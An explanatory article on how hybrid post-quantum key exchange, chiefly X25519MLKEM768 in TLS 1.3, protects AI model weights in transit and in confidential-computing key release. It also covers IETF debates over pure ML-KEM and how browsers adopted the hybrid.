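# Hybrid post-quantum key exchange for AI model weights in transit and in confidential computing

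## Which keys protect model weights on their way to a running GPU?

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a full copy can run the model, retrain it or pass it on, so a company that has spent heavily on training has good reason to encrypt the weights wherever they travel. Two kinds of cryptography protect them. Symmetric cryptography uses one secret key both to encrypt and to decrypt, usually with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). AES-256 is the version with a 256-bit key. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one published and one private. It is far too slow for bulk data and is used instead to get a symmetric key safely to another party, or to sign a message so that others can check where it came from.

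A sufficiently large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods in general use, but not AES-256. Post-quantum cryptography replaces those methods with ones designed to resist such a computer. During the transition, many systems use a hybrid key exchange, which combines an old method and a new one so that the resulting key stays secret if at least one of them remains unbroken. How much this matters for model weights depends on where along their route only a public-key method keeps an eavesdropper from obtaining a symmetric key.

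### From the storage bucket to the rented machine

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) gives test results for a model with 397 billion parameters stored at one byte each, or about 400 gigabytes of weights. A single 32-byte AES-256 key is enough to encrypt all of them, so their security on the way to the GPU depends largely on who can get that key.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a design for one such route in detail. Anthropic presented the work as an early sketch, but the GPU maker NVIDIA has since published a reference architecture that follows much the same order, so the design is a fair guide to what vendors have in mind.

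The model's owner first encrypts the weights with a symmetric key, called the data key, and uploads them to a storage bucket at a cloud provider. A key service encrypts the data key with another key that it holds, a step called key wrapping. The owner can store the wrapped data key beside the weights because only the key service can unwrap it. In cloud key services, the wrapping key is usually symmetric too. In that case, the stored files don't rely on public-key cryptography, so a thief who copies the bucket today could not use a quantum computer to decrypt the weights later.

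The encrypted files then have to reach the rented machine. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lets the owner pack them into the machine's disk image, mount them from encrypted storage or fetch them after the machine has started. A fetch over the network normally runs over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most web and cloud connections. TLS opens with a handshake that includes a key exchange, which gives both ends the same secret even though anyone on the line can read the messages. The server also signs part of the handshake with a long-term private key, so the client can check that it has reached the right server. Both ends then derive keys from the shared secret and use them to encrypt everything that follows with a symmetric cipher, usually AES.

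On this part of the path, the weights are encrypted twice, first under the data key and then by TLS. An eavesdropper who breaks the TLS layer finds only ciphertext under the data key. However, some storage services hold the data key themselves and decrypt the files before sending them. TLS is then the only encryption on the wire, and the weights' secrecy in transit depends on its key exchange.

The connection ends in an enclave, meaning any environment that hardware isolates so that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read the memory inside. With Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two features of server processors, the enclave is an entire virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that the processor gives each of these virtual machines its own temporary AES key. An engine in the memory controller uses that key to encrypt data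 written to memory and decrypt data read from it. No other party needs the key, so this step involves no key exchange.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the enclave has no network connection of its own. Its messages go through a tunnel to programs on the host, which forward them to the bucket and the key service. The host's operator can't read the enclave's memory, but can therefore copy every encrypted byte that goes in or out.

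### How the enclave gets the data key

The enclave's program cannot contain the data key, because anyone with the program file could extract it. The enclave has to get the key from an outside key service after start-up, and the service needs some assurance about the machine requesting it. Attestation provides that assurance through a hardware-signed statement of which code and configuration the enclave is running. The processor computes hashes of the software present at launch, known as measurements, and signs them with a key whose certificate chains back to the manufacturer.

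Key release is the step in which the key service checks an attestation and sends the enclave the data key. Combining Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design with NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, it runs roughly like this:

1. The enclave opens a TLS connection to the key service, through the host.
2. The checking side sends a nonce, a fresh random number that prevents anyone from replaying an old attestation.
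3. The enclave generates a temporary key pair, and the hardware signs an attestation that carries the temporary public key and is tied to the nonce.
4. The key service checks the signature, the measurements and the owner's policy. NVIDIA's version also requires signed evidence from the GPU.
5. The key service unwraps the data key, encrypts it under the enclave's public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the private key that opens it.

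*Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, from the vendor Confidential AI, gives the example of a model provider that ships an encrypted volume of weights to a customer's own storage. A program that differs from the approved one, or the approved program started with different arguments, can read the encrypted volume but doesn't receive the key to decrypt it.

Public-key cryptography does two jobs in this sequence. A signature lets the key service check that it is dealing with the right enclave (step 3), and encryption under a public key keeps the data key secret on its way back (step 5). A key encapsulation mechanism, or KEM, can do the second job by using the receiver's public key to deliver a fresh shared secret to that receiver. The *KEM* glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, describes three algorithms. The receiver runs KeyGen to make a key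 pair, the sender runs Encaps on the public key to produce a secret and a ciphertext, and the receiver runs Decaps on the ciphertext to recover the same secret. The sender does not choose the secret, so a key service that used a KEM would use the secret as an AES key to wrap the data key. KEMs matter here because ML-KEM, the post-quantum algorithm that NIST standardised in 2024 for setting up keys, is one.

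The location of the key service determines how far the released key travels. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a service in the same cloud as the GPU, one on the model owner's own machine, and one inside the enclave. A service on the owner's machine may have to send the data key across the public internet. A service inside the enclave generates the key there and never sends it out, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 security levels for weights as requiring this for the most sensitive models. This design is harder to build because some enclaves have no persistent storage for a key. The weights must also enter the enclave unencrypted, or encrypted under another key, before the new key can protect them.

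### From the processor to the GPU

The enclave does not protect PCIe, the bus that connects the GPU to the processor. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host may read or alter traffic on the bus. To protect this traffic, NVIDIA offers a confidential mode on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The driver in the enclave and a processor on the GPU run a key exchange under SPDM, a protocol for authenticating devices, and derive symmetric keys from the result. The GPU identifies itself with signatures backed by a private key fused into the chip at manufacture.

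The enclave then decrypts the weights with the data key, encrypts them again under a key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a buffer that both can reach. The GPU copies them into its own memory and decrypts them there. The data key therefore doesn't protect the weights on the bus. An eavesdropper who recorded the PCIe traffic and later broke the SPDM key exchange would get the weights without needing the bucket, the TLS session or the released key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a layout in which the key service releases the data key directly to the accelerator and the processor only forwards ciphertext. That would keep the weights under their original encryption on the bus, but key release would have to run on the GPU.

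On machines with several GPUs, the NVLink connections between them are also encrypted, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). This encryption does not extend to the GPU's main memory. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that the weights there are plaintext protected by access controls, because decrypting them at every read would slow the computation too much.

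### Why the key exchange is the weak point

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography on the difficulty of a related problem, the discrete logarithm. Both problems have a hidden periodic structure. Shor's algorithm, which runs only on a quantum computer, finds the period efficiently and uses it to compute the private key from the public key. AES has no known structure of this kind. Sarah D. (2024) explained in *On the Practical cost of Grover for AES Key Recovery* that the best known quantum attack on AES is Grover's algorithm, a general search method that reduces the number of guesses to about its square root. For AES-256, that still leaves around 2¹²⁸ steps.

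In April 2026 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda estimated that breaking AES-128 with Grover's algorithm would take about 4 × 10²³ times the resources needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve with Shor's. Using AES-256 multiplies the resources needed by a further factor of roughly 2⁶⁴. According to *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), NIST does not expect to move away from its existing symmetric standards. An attacker with a quantum computer would therefore target the few hundred or few thousand bytes that set up the key rather than the 400 gigabytes of ciphertext.

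An attacker can also record a key exchange today and break it once a large enough quantum computer exists. In an elliptic-curve exchange such as X25519, both sides know a public point G on the curve. One side picks a secret number a and sends aG, which is G added to itself a times. The other picks b and sends bG. Each can then compute abG, the shared secret. A listener sees only aG and bG and can't feasibly compute abG from them today. With a quantum computer, the attacker could later use Shor's algorithm to recover a from the recorded aG, compute abG, and decrypt the rest of the recorded session. This attack is called "harvest now, decrypt later", and the two parties can't undo it afterwards. Forward secrecy, which means using a new temporary key for every session, doesn't prevent it. Forward secrecy limits the damage when someone steals a long-term key, but here the attacker breaks the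 temporary key itself.

A signature only has to be secure when it is checked. A forged attestation made in 2040 cannot change what a key service sent in 2026 after accepting a genuine one. Moody and colleagues conclude that systems may keep using the old signature algorithms until a capable quantum computer arrives, and must then disable them. Otherwise, an attacker with such a computer could compute a signing key from its public certificate, sign a false attestation containing the attacker's own public key, and get the key service to deliver the data key. This deadline is later than the one for key exchange, but hardware may need to be prepared well before it. Moody and colleagues point out that, for signed software, some devices cannot change their verification code after manufacture, so the choice of algorithm has to account for how long the device will be in use.

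Mosca's theorem gives a deadline for migrating key exchange. Let X be the number of years data must stay secret, Y the years a migration takes and Z the years until a capable quantum computer exists. Migration has to begin before X + Y exceeds Z. X is debatable for model weights. A commercial model may lose most of its market value within a few years, but one with dangerous capabilities could stay dangerous for much longer, even after better models come out. Y is often larger than X. Moody and colleagues estimate that moving from a standard to full use has historically taken 10 to 20 years, so even weights that must stay secret for only three years would require migration to start at least 13 years before a capable quantum computer exists.

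How useful a recording is to an eavesdropper depends on the link. On the network, the eavesdropper needs both the encrypted weights and the exchange that released the data key, which may travel over different lines at different times. The weights are easier to get, because owners can keep the ciphertext in ordinary storage on the assumption that it is useless without the key. Key release has two public-key layers, with the enclave's temporary key inside and TLS outside. If TLS runs all the way into the enclave, one post-quantum layer is enough to stop an eavesdropper from recovering the data key from a recording. The PCIe bus has only one public-key layer, but far fewer people can eavesdrop there.

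| Link | Public-key operation that sets up or delivers a key | Public-key signature | Who could record the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner to storage bucket | TLS key exchange | Storage server signs the handshake | Network carriers; the cloud's network staff |
| Storage bucket to enclave | TLS key exchange | Storage server signs the handshake | The same, plus the operator of the host machine |
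| Key service to enclave (key release) | TLS key exchange; key wrapping under the enclave's public key | Key service signs the handshake; processor and GPU sign attestations | The host's operator; anyone on the network between the two |
| Enclave to GPU over PCIe | SPDM key exchange | GPU signs with a key that rests on its fused identity | Whoever controls the host or has physical access to the bus |

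## How does the X25519MLKEM768 key exchange work?

X25519MLKEM768 runs two key exchanges inside one TLS handshake, the elliptic-curve exchange X25519 and ML-KEM-768, which is the middle of ML-KEM's three standard sizes. Both ends derive the session keys from the two results together, so an eavesdropper needs both results to compute the same keys.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS, defines the method in two documents. *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron), published in July 2026 as RFC 9954, gives a general recipe for combining key exchanges. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues), published a month later as RFC 10024, applies the recipe to ML-KEM and specifies the exact byte layout. Both apply only to TLS 1.3, so a server that still runs TLS 1.2 has to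 upgrade first.

### The handshake, message by message

TLS 1.3 calls any key exchange method a "group" because its original methods all came from the same branch of mathematics as X25519. Each group has a number, and the number for X25519MLKEM768 is 4588. The client and server treat the number as an opaque label, so they can negotiate a hybrid the same way as any other group.

The client first sends a ClientHello message, which lists the groups it accepts and includes a key share, the client's half of the exchange, for one or more groups that the server is likely to choose. Sending the share before the server chooses saves a round trip if the guess is right. For X25519MLKEM768, the client generates two fresh key pairs and sends both public keys in a 1,216-byte share. The 1,184-byte ML-KEM-768 key comes first, followed by the 32-byte X25519 key. The share has no separator between them because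 both sides know the sizes in advance. The keys appear in the reverse of their order in the name, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute to historical reasons.

Clients often add a second, purely classical share for servers that don't support ML-KEM. Mozilla's *Accelerating our post-quantum transition* (2026) lists three shares for Firefox: the hybrid, plain X25519 and the elliptic curve P-256. If the server doesn't recognise group 4588, it picks a classical share and the connection goes ahead without post-quantum protection. Stebila and colleagues made this kind of compatibility a design goal. Because of this fallback, an owner sending weights can't assume that a hybrid-capable client used the hybrid for a given transfer. The owner has to check the group each connection negotiated, or configure the client to refuse the classical groups.

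A server that accepts the hybrid first checks that the client's ML-KEM public key has the right length and contains only numbers within the permitted range. If the check fails, the server must abort with an illegal_parameter alert. Otherwise it runs Encaps on the key, which produces a 32-byte secret and a 1,088-byte ciphertext, and generates its own X25519 key pair. It then sends a ServerHello message with a 1,120-byte share, which consists of the ciphertext followed by the server's 32-byte X25519 public key.

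The client checks that the ciphertext has the right length for the group, then runs Decaps to recover the 32-byte ML-KEM secret. It ends the connection with an illegal_parameter alert if the length is wrong, or internal_error if Decaps fails for any other reason. Both sides also compute the X25519 secret and must reject it if it is all zeros. A few special points produce that result regardless of the other side's private key, so an attacker who sent one would know the X25519 secret in advance.

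Each end now has two 32-byte secrets and joins them into one 64-byte string, with the ML-KEM secret first. NIST permits software to derive keys from two joined secrets as long as the first came from a method approved under the US Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS). The FIPS rules also require a certified implementation of that method. NIST has approved ML-KEM, but not X25519, for setting up keys, so the ML-KEM secret has to come first. The order does not affect security.

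The 64 bytes then enter the TLS key schedule, the chain of calculations that turns a shared secret into working keys. The chain uses HKDF, a key derivation function built from a hash function. Its Extract step condenses an input and a second value, called the salt, into one key. The steps that matter here are:

1. Shared secret = ML-KEM secret ‖ X25519 secret (‖ means "followed by").
2. Handshake Secret = HKDF-Extract(salt, shared secret), where the salt comes from an earlier step.
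3. Main Secret = HKDF-Extract(salt derived from the Handshake Secret, 0).

In a classical connection, the 32-byte X25519 secret goes into step 2 by itself. The hybrid replaces it with the 64-byte string and leaves the rest of the schedule unchanged.

At steps 2 and 3, both ends derive several working keys, mixing in a hash of the transcript, which is all the handshake messages up to that point. Keys from the Handshake Secret encrypt the rest of the handshake, and keys from the Main Secret encrypt the data, including all of the model weights.

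The server proves its identity by sending its certificate, a signature over the transcript and a final checksum called Finished. If an attacker on the line deletes X25519MLKEM768 from the ClientHello to push both ends onto a weaker group, the client's and server's transcripts will differ and the signature will not verify. To succeed, the attacker would have to forge a signature while the handshake is in progress. RFC 9954 therefore covers only secrecy and leaves signatures for later.

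### How ML-KEM hides a secret in noise

A toy version with small numbers shows the main idea. All arithmetic is modulo 97, so results wrap around to stay between 0 and 96.

The receiver, which in TLS is the client, takes a public number a = 20, a secret s = 3 and a small error e = 1. It computes

t = a·s + e = 20·3 + 1 = 61

and publishes a and t. Without the error, t would be 60, and anyone could divide by 20 to find s. Division works modulo 97 too, and dividing 61 by 20 gives 37, which is wrong. The error has hidden the secret, though only barely. An attacker who tries errors of −1, 0 and 1 gets 71, 37 and 3 as candidates, and may guess that the small one is right.

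The sender wants to send a single bit, 1. It encodes the bit as 48, which is about half of 97. A 0 would be encoded as 0. The sender picks its own small secret r = 2 and two small errors, e₁ = 1 and e₂ = −1, and computes

u = a·r + e₁ = 40 + 1 = 41

v = t·r + e₂ + 48 = 122 − 1 + 48 = 169, which is 72 modulo 97.

It sends u and v. The receiver computes v − s·u = 72 − 3·41 = −51, which is 46 modulo 97. Since 46 is much closer to 48 than to 0, the receiver reads a 1.

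The result is close to 48 because the large terms cancel. Both t·r and s·u contain a·s·r, so subtracting one from the other leaves 48 + e·r + e₂ − s·e₁ = 48 + 2 − 1 − 3 = 46. The remaining noise is small because it comes only from small numbers. For a 0 bit, the same errors would have left −2, or 95, which is next to 0 on the clock. The receiver would misread the bit only if the noise reached about 24 in either direction.

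An eavesdropper sees 20, 61, 41 and 72. To recover the bit, they would have to subtract t·r from v, but r is hidden in u the same way s is hidden in t.

ML-KEM replaces each of these numbers with polynomials, each a list of 256 coefficients modulo 3,329. In ML-KEM-768, a becomes a three-by-three grid of polynomials, and s and e become columns of three, with 768 small coefficients each. The 768 coefficients of t take 12 bits each, or 1,152 bytes, and a 32-byte seed lets the sender regenerate the grid, so the public key is 1,184 bytes. The sender rounds the coefficients of u to 10 bits and those of v to 4 bits, so the ciphertext is 960 + 128 = 1,088 bytes. Each coefficient of v carries one bit, so each ciphertext delivers 256 bits.

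Trying out errors took three attempts in the toy example, but it is infeasible with 768 errors at once. The underlying problem, Module Learning With Errors, is a lattice problem because the possible values of a·s form a regular grid of points, or lattice, in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The public t lies slightly off one of those points, and the attacker has to work out which one. Alotaibi, Fetais and Al-Kuwari (2026) list ML-KEM-768 in NIST's security category 3, which means breaking it is roughly as hard as searching for an AES-192 key, and ML-KEM-1024 in category 5, which corresponds to AES-256.

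The toy has another weakness that changing its sizes would not fix. An attacker may be able to send the receiver made-up ciphertexts and learn which bit it reads from each, perhaps by seeing whether the connection continues. Suppose the attacker sends u = 1 and v = 26. The receiver computes 26 − 3 = 23 and reads a 0. With v = 28, it gets 25 and reads a 1. The bit changes when v − s passes 24, halfway between 0 and 48, so the attacker learns that s is 3.

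TLS 1.3 lets a client reuse a temporary key. Stebila and colleagues cite an attack that exploits such reuse to recover the private key of an unprotected lattice KEM after a few thousand samples. They therefore require any KEM in a TLS hybrid to stay secure even if a client reuses its public key.

ML-KEM meets the requirement with the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, which adds a re-encryption check. The sender chooses only one random value, the 256-bit message m, and hashes it together with a hash of the public key to produce both the shared secret and the randomness from which it derives r, e₁ and e₂. The receiver decrypts m, repeats the sender's entire calculation and compares the result with the ciphertext it received. The result matches any ciphertext an honest sender produced, but it would not match the attacker's v = 26. When the comparison fails, Decaps returns a random-looking secret instead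 of an error. The two ends then have different keys, so the handshake fails at the Finished message and the attacker learns nothing about s.

### Why an attacker has to break both halves

An attacker who records a hybrid connection now and runs Shor's algorithm on it years later would recover the X25519 secret, which is the last 32 bytes of the 64-byte string. The first 32 bytes would still be unknown, and guessing them would take up to 2²⁵⁶ attempts. If ML-KEM fails instead, the attacker learns the first 32 bytes but not the last 32.

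For the session keys to be safe in both cases, HKDF-Extract's output must look random to anyone who lacks one half of the input, even if they know or choose the other half. A function with this property for either half is called a dual pseudorandom function, or dual PRF. Bindel and colleagues proved in 2019 that combining two secrets with a dual PRF gives a secure result if at least one of the secrets is secure. Stebila and colleagues point out that the TLS construction has the same form, so the proof covers it under certain conditions.

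One condition is that the hash function behaves as a dual PRF, which cryptographers assume about the standard hash functions but have not proved. Another is that both secrets have a fixed length. If the lengths could vary, two different pairs of secrets could give the same keys, because "12" and "3" join into the same string as "1" and "23". Stebila and colleagues add that secrets of varying length can leak information through the time it takes to hash them, as happened in the Lucky Thirteen and Raccoon attacks on TLS.

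The proof also assumes that the two halves are independent, but in real software they share code and a source of random numbers. Alotaibi and colleagues note that a flaw in a shared implementation is one way the assumption could fail. For instance, a bug that lets an attacker read a server's memory could expose both secrets. The client recovers m exactly, and m may be raw output from the server's random number generator. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that if the generator is weak, a malicious client could use m to work out the generator's internal state and predict its other outputs, including the server's X25519 secrets.

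They also warn that a similar combination may not be secure in other protocols, because its security in TLS depends on the transcript. X25519 ignores one bit of every 32-byte share it receives, so an attacker can flip that bit to produce a different message that leads to the same secret. If a protocol computes its key by hashing only the two secrets, an attacker who wants the key to a recorded message could flip the bit and submit the altered copy to the receiver as a new message. If the receiver then revealed anything about the key it derived, the attacker would learn the original key without breaking either algorithm. TLS prevents this attack because its transcript includes every byte of both shares, so a flipped bit changes all the working keys. A hybrid designed for another purpose, such as wrapping a data key for an enclave, has to bind the shares to the key in some equivalent way.

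### The two groups with NIST curves

Kwiatkowski and colleagues define two more hybrid groups, which replace X25519 with the NIST curves P-256 and P-384.

| Group | Client share (bytes) | Server share (bytes) | Shared secret (bytes) | Marked as recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,184 + 32 = 1,216 | 1,088 + 32 = 1,120 | 32 ML-KEM + 32 X25519 = 64 | Yes |
| SecP256r1MLKEM768 | 65 + 1,184 = 1,249 | 65 + 1,088 = 1,153 | 32 P-256 + 32 ML-KEM = 64 | No |
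| SecP384r1MLKEM1024 | 97 + 1,568 = 1,665 | 97 + 1,568 = 1,665 | 48 P-384 + 32 ML-KEM = 80 | No |

In SecP256r1MLKEM768 and SecP384r1MLKEM1024, the elliptic-curve secret comes first, so an organisation that must follow FIPS needs a certified implementation of only the curve. With X25519MLKEM768, the ML-KEM code must be certified instead. Certified P-256 code will stay easier to find than certified ML-KEM code for some years. SecP256r1MLKEM768 offers no more post-quantum strength than X25519MLKEM768, so compliance is the main reason to choose it. SecP384r1MLKEM1024 is stronger in both parts and is the only one of the three that uses ML-KEM-1024.

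Sending key shares for several hybrids at once adds a lot of data to the handshake. A client that sent shares for both X25519MLKEM768 and SecP256r1MLKEM768 would send 2,465 bytes, including two ML-KEM-768 public keys. A client can instead list a group without sending a share for it. If the server selects that group, it requests a retry, which adds a round trip.

The IETF registry of TLS groups shows whether each group is recommended. An N means only that the IETF has taken no position on whether the method is suitable. According to the approval notice for the IETF's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3*, the working group could not agree on which hybrids to recommend and at first recommended none. It then sent the document through the approval process a second time solely to mark X25519MLKEM768 as recommended.

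### Should TLS keep the elliptic curve at all?

The NSA sets the cryptographic rules for US national security systems, and its preference for ML-KEM without a classical partner has divided the IETF's TLS working group. Its current rules, CNSA 2.0, date from 2022 and require ML-KEM-1024 for key exchange, but it is less clear how firmly they exclude hybrids. In a June message to the working group, Bernstein (2026), who designed the curve behind X25519, quoted two NSA positions. An official document allows for hybrids where protocol standards, product availability or interoperability call for them, but an NSA employee wrote that the agency was looking for products with standalone ML-KEM-1024. Contractors who want to sell to the US government therefore have a reason to offer standalone ML-KEM-1024.

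*ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2025) is a draft specification that defines three groups that use ML-KEM alone, one for each size. The IETF slides for the draft present a pure group as simpler because it needs no duplicate key shares and no logic for mixing algorithms. Other supporters argued that a pure group would perform better, and that organisations which adopt a hybrid now will have to migrate again when they drop the elliptic curve.

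The performance argument for leaving out X25519 is weak for bulk transfers. It saves only 32 of the client's 1,216 bytes, 32 of the server's 1,120, and a little computation. The Linux and free software news site LWN reported that this argument failed to convince other participants when Firefox and Chrome already used hybrids. A possible second migration is a more serious concern, since changing cryptography in large systems takes years.

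Bernstein's main objection concerns software bugs rather than the mathematics of ML-KEM. Bernstein estimated bug rates in implementations of ML-DSA, NIST's lattice-based signature standard, from code size, checked the estimate against known bugs, and forecast millions of breakable ML-DSA keys in TLS in both 2027 and 2028. For ML-KEM, Bernstein expects fewer bugs per implementation, because the code is shorter and somewhat older, but many more keys in use. If a bug exposes the ML-KEM secret, X25519 still protects a hybrid exchange, while a pure ML-KEM exchange has no other protection. Keeping X25519 adds little risk, because its code is already in every TLS library and combining the two secrets takes very little code.

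The forecast is for ML-DSA. Bernstein argues that it extends to ML-KEM, but there is no published figure for that. Better engineering would also reduce the danger. Mozilla says Firefox uses formally verified implementations of ML-KEM, in which mathematical proofs rule out certain classes of bug. That protects connections only if the server's software is equally sound, which an owner sending weights to a cloud provider usually can't check.

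Supporters of the draft mostly answered that it doesn't ask anyone to give up hybrids. Dukhovni (2026) wrote in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* that it provides a stable specification for people who have chosen pure ML-KEM anyway. The document would be informational rather than a standard, and the registry would mark its groups N. Bernstein replied that few purchasing managers ever look at the registry and that most readers take any RFC as an endorsement. Both claims are plausible, and the disagreement is about how buyers behave.

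Suspicion of the NSA in this dispute can obscure what the critics claim. Williams (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, noted that Bernstein has not alleged that ML-KEM has a backdoor or even that it is weak, only that it might be weak. Williams also found the cryptographer Sophie Schmieg's case against a backdoor convincing, but her case does not address the objection about bugs.

*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026) describes how the pure ML-KEM draft moved through the IETF. The working group's first call for comments ended in December 2025 without consensus. After a third call, the chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July 2026 and put support at about seven in ten among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Bernstein and the cryptographers Tanja Lange and Nadim Kobeissi remained opposed. When a European Commission official asked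 how the chairs had counted, they declined to publish further analysis. The draft then went to the whole IETF for comments until 13 August.

*Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later* (Ristic, 2026) describes an experiment that Google and Cloudflare began in 2019 with two post-quantum KEMs, including SIKE. Three years later, researchers broke SIKE. Because the experiment used hybrids, an elliptic curve still protected its connections. With SIKE alone, anyone who had recorded the connections could have decrypted them.

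The 2026 attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, is mathematically closer to ML-KEM. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had come through two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

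The attack doesn't carry over to ML-KEM directly, because HAWK rests on a different lattice problem. HAWK's public key describes a disguised grid of whole-number points, and the attacker has to find the change of coordinates that reveals it. This is the lattice isomorphism problem, which doesn't involve noisy equations like those that protect s in ML-KEM. ML-KEM has also been examined for longer, in a NIST selection process that ran from 2016 to 2024. But HAWK shows how quickly an AI-assisted attack can overturn the results of years of review, and the X25519 half of a hybrid is there to protect traffic if that happens to ML-KEM. Withdrawing a broken KEM would not protect recorded traffic that had relied on it alone.

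In November 2026, Anthropic published results on the problems that ML-KEM rests on. According to the company's summary, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, a new quantum algorithm solves some of these problems faster than earlier methods, but only at key sizes far larger than anyone uses. At the sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that an independent panel of cryptographers agreed that the attack falls far short of compromising NIST's standards, but still advised organisations to use the highest security levels available.

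Days later, on 2 December 2026, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately, citing discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to the government. Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that someone has found a classical attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, including P-256 and the curve behind X25519, the classical half of the hybrid. The advisory mentions no leap in quantum computing, and its examples of algorithms to look for include every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, but omit RSA.

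The government has not confirmed this. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST did not name an algorithm in its statement, and that the former NSA official Rob Joyce thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. Mozilla has not seen the findings either, but it understands that there has been a substantial classical advance against at least one widely deployed public-key system, and it assumes that well-resourced states could now exploit that advance.

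If Valsorda is right, X25519 offers less protection against a failure of ML-KEM than supporters of hybrids believed. X25519MLKEM768 would still be at least as strong as pure ML-KEM-768, and far stronger than the classical connections that many servers still use. In its advisory, the NSA itself tells operators who need a hybrid to follow RFC 10024, and Valsorda advises moving TLS connections to X25519MLKEM768 as soon as possible.

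SecP384r1MLKEM1024 is a better choice for an owner who controls the software at both ends of a transfer. It uses the largest size of ML-KEM, as the panel advised, and a curve that the NSA still accepts as a stopgap. Each handshake is 994 bytes larger than with X25519MLKEM768, which is negligible next to 400 gigabytes of weights.

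## How did browsers and web servers adopt it, and how much traffic uses it?

Google first tested post-quantum key exchange in Chrome in July 2016, eight years before NIST published ML-KEM. Google's *Experimenting with Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2016) describes the test, which combined X25519 with New Hope, a lattice-based algorithm, on a small fraction of connections between desktop Chrome and Google's servers. The test ended that November, and nobody reported a broken connection. ImperialViolet's *CECPQ1 results* (2016), a blog post by one of the engineers who ran it, reports that the median connection took one millisecond longer and the slowest 5% took 20 milliseconds longer.

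Later tests did break connections, largely because TLS had changed. In TLS 1.2, which the 2016 test used, the client sends its key only after the server has chosen a method, so servers that didn't support New Hope never received the larger messages. TLS 1.3 puts the key share in the ClientHello, so even servers that can't use it receive it.

Google's engineers therefore tested how large a ClientHello servers would accept. ImperialViolet's *Post-quantum confidentiality for TLS* (2018) reports that they contacted 2,500 popular sites with up to 10,000 bytes of padding in the ClientHello, roughly the size of the keys in lattice schemes that lack ML-KEM's compact polynomial structure. At 10,000 bytes, 21 sites failed, including LinkedIn and python.org. Eight still failed at 9,999 bytes, and these seemed to reject any ClientHello over 3,970 bytes. Schemes with a structure like ML-KEM's need only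 about 1,100 bytes, so Google concentrated on those.

NIST was years from choosing an algorithm, and the engineers expected to replace whatever they deployed. ImperialViolet's *CECPQ2* (2018) explains that they went ahead because faults in network equipment had already delayed TLS 1.3 for more than two years, and waiting for the standard would have meant finding the next faults late.

In 2019, Google and Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, compared SIKE with HRSS, a lattice algorithm, each paired with X25519. SIKE's keys were less than a third the size of HRSS's, but it needed far more computation, according to Cloudflare's *The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment*. ImperialViolet's *Real-world measurements of structured-lattices and supersingular isogenies in TLS* (2019) reports that SIKE's smaller messages were an advantage only for the slowest 5% of connections. The test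 left out devices with older processors, which would have run SIKE slowest, so the lattice hybrid's real advantage was probably larger.

Google then began giving the HRSS hybrid to ordinary users. According to Chromium's *CECPQ2*, Chrome 91 used the hybrid only for domain names beginning with "aa", so that engineers could recognise related bug reports. Chrome 92 extended it to every name beginning with "a", which exposed bugs in Fortigate firewalls and possibly in Palo Alto Networks devices. Google turned the hybrid off by default in the next release. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) estimates that Chrome would probably have increased its use of post-quantum key exchange five years earlier without such faults.

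### From draft Kyber to the final standard

In October 2022, Cloudflare turned on a hybrid of X25519 and Kyber, the draft form of ML-KEM, for nearly all the sites it serves. The Chromium Blog (2023) announced a Kyber hybrid for Chrome in August 2023. Google enabled it for 10% of desktop users and held it at that level for several months while vendors fixed their products. In March 2024, *Intent to Ship* (Adrian, 2024) proposed making it the default on desktop, and Chrome 124 did so the next month.

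Chrome enabled the hybrid on Android in November 2024, later than on desktop, because the longer handshake noticeably slowed page loads on phones, which often have slower connections. On desktop, Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography* reports that the hybrid made the median handshake 4% longer, which had no noticeable effect on how fast pages loaded.

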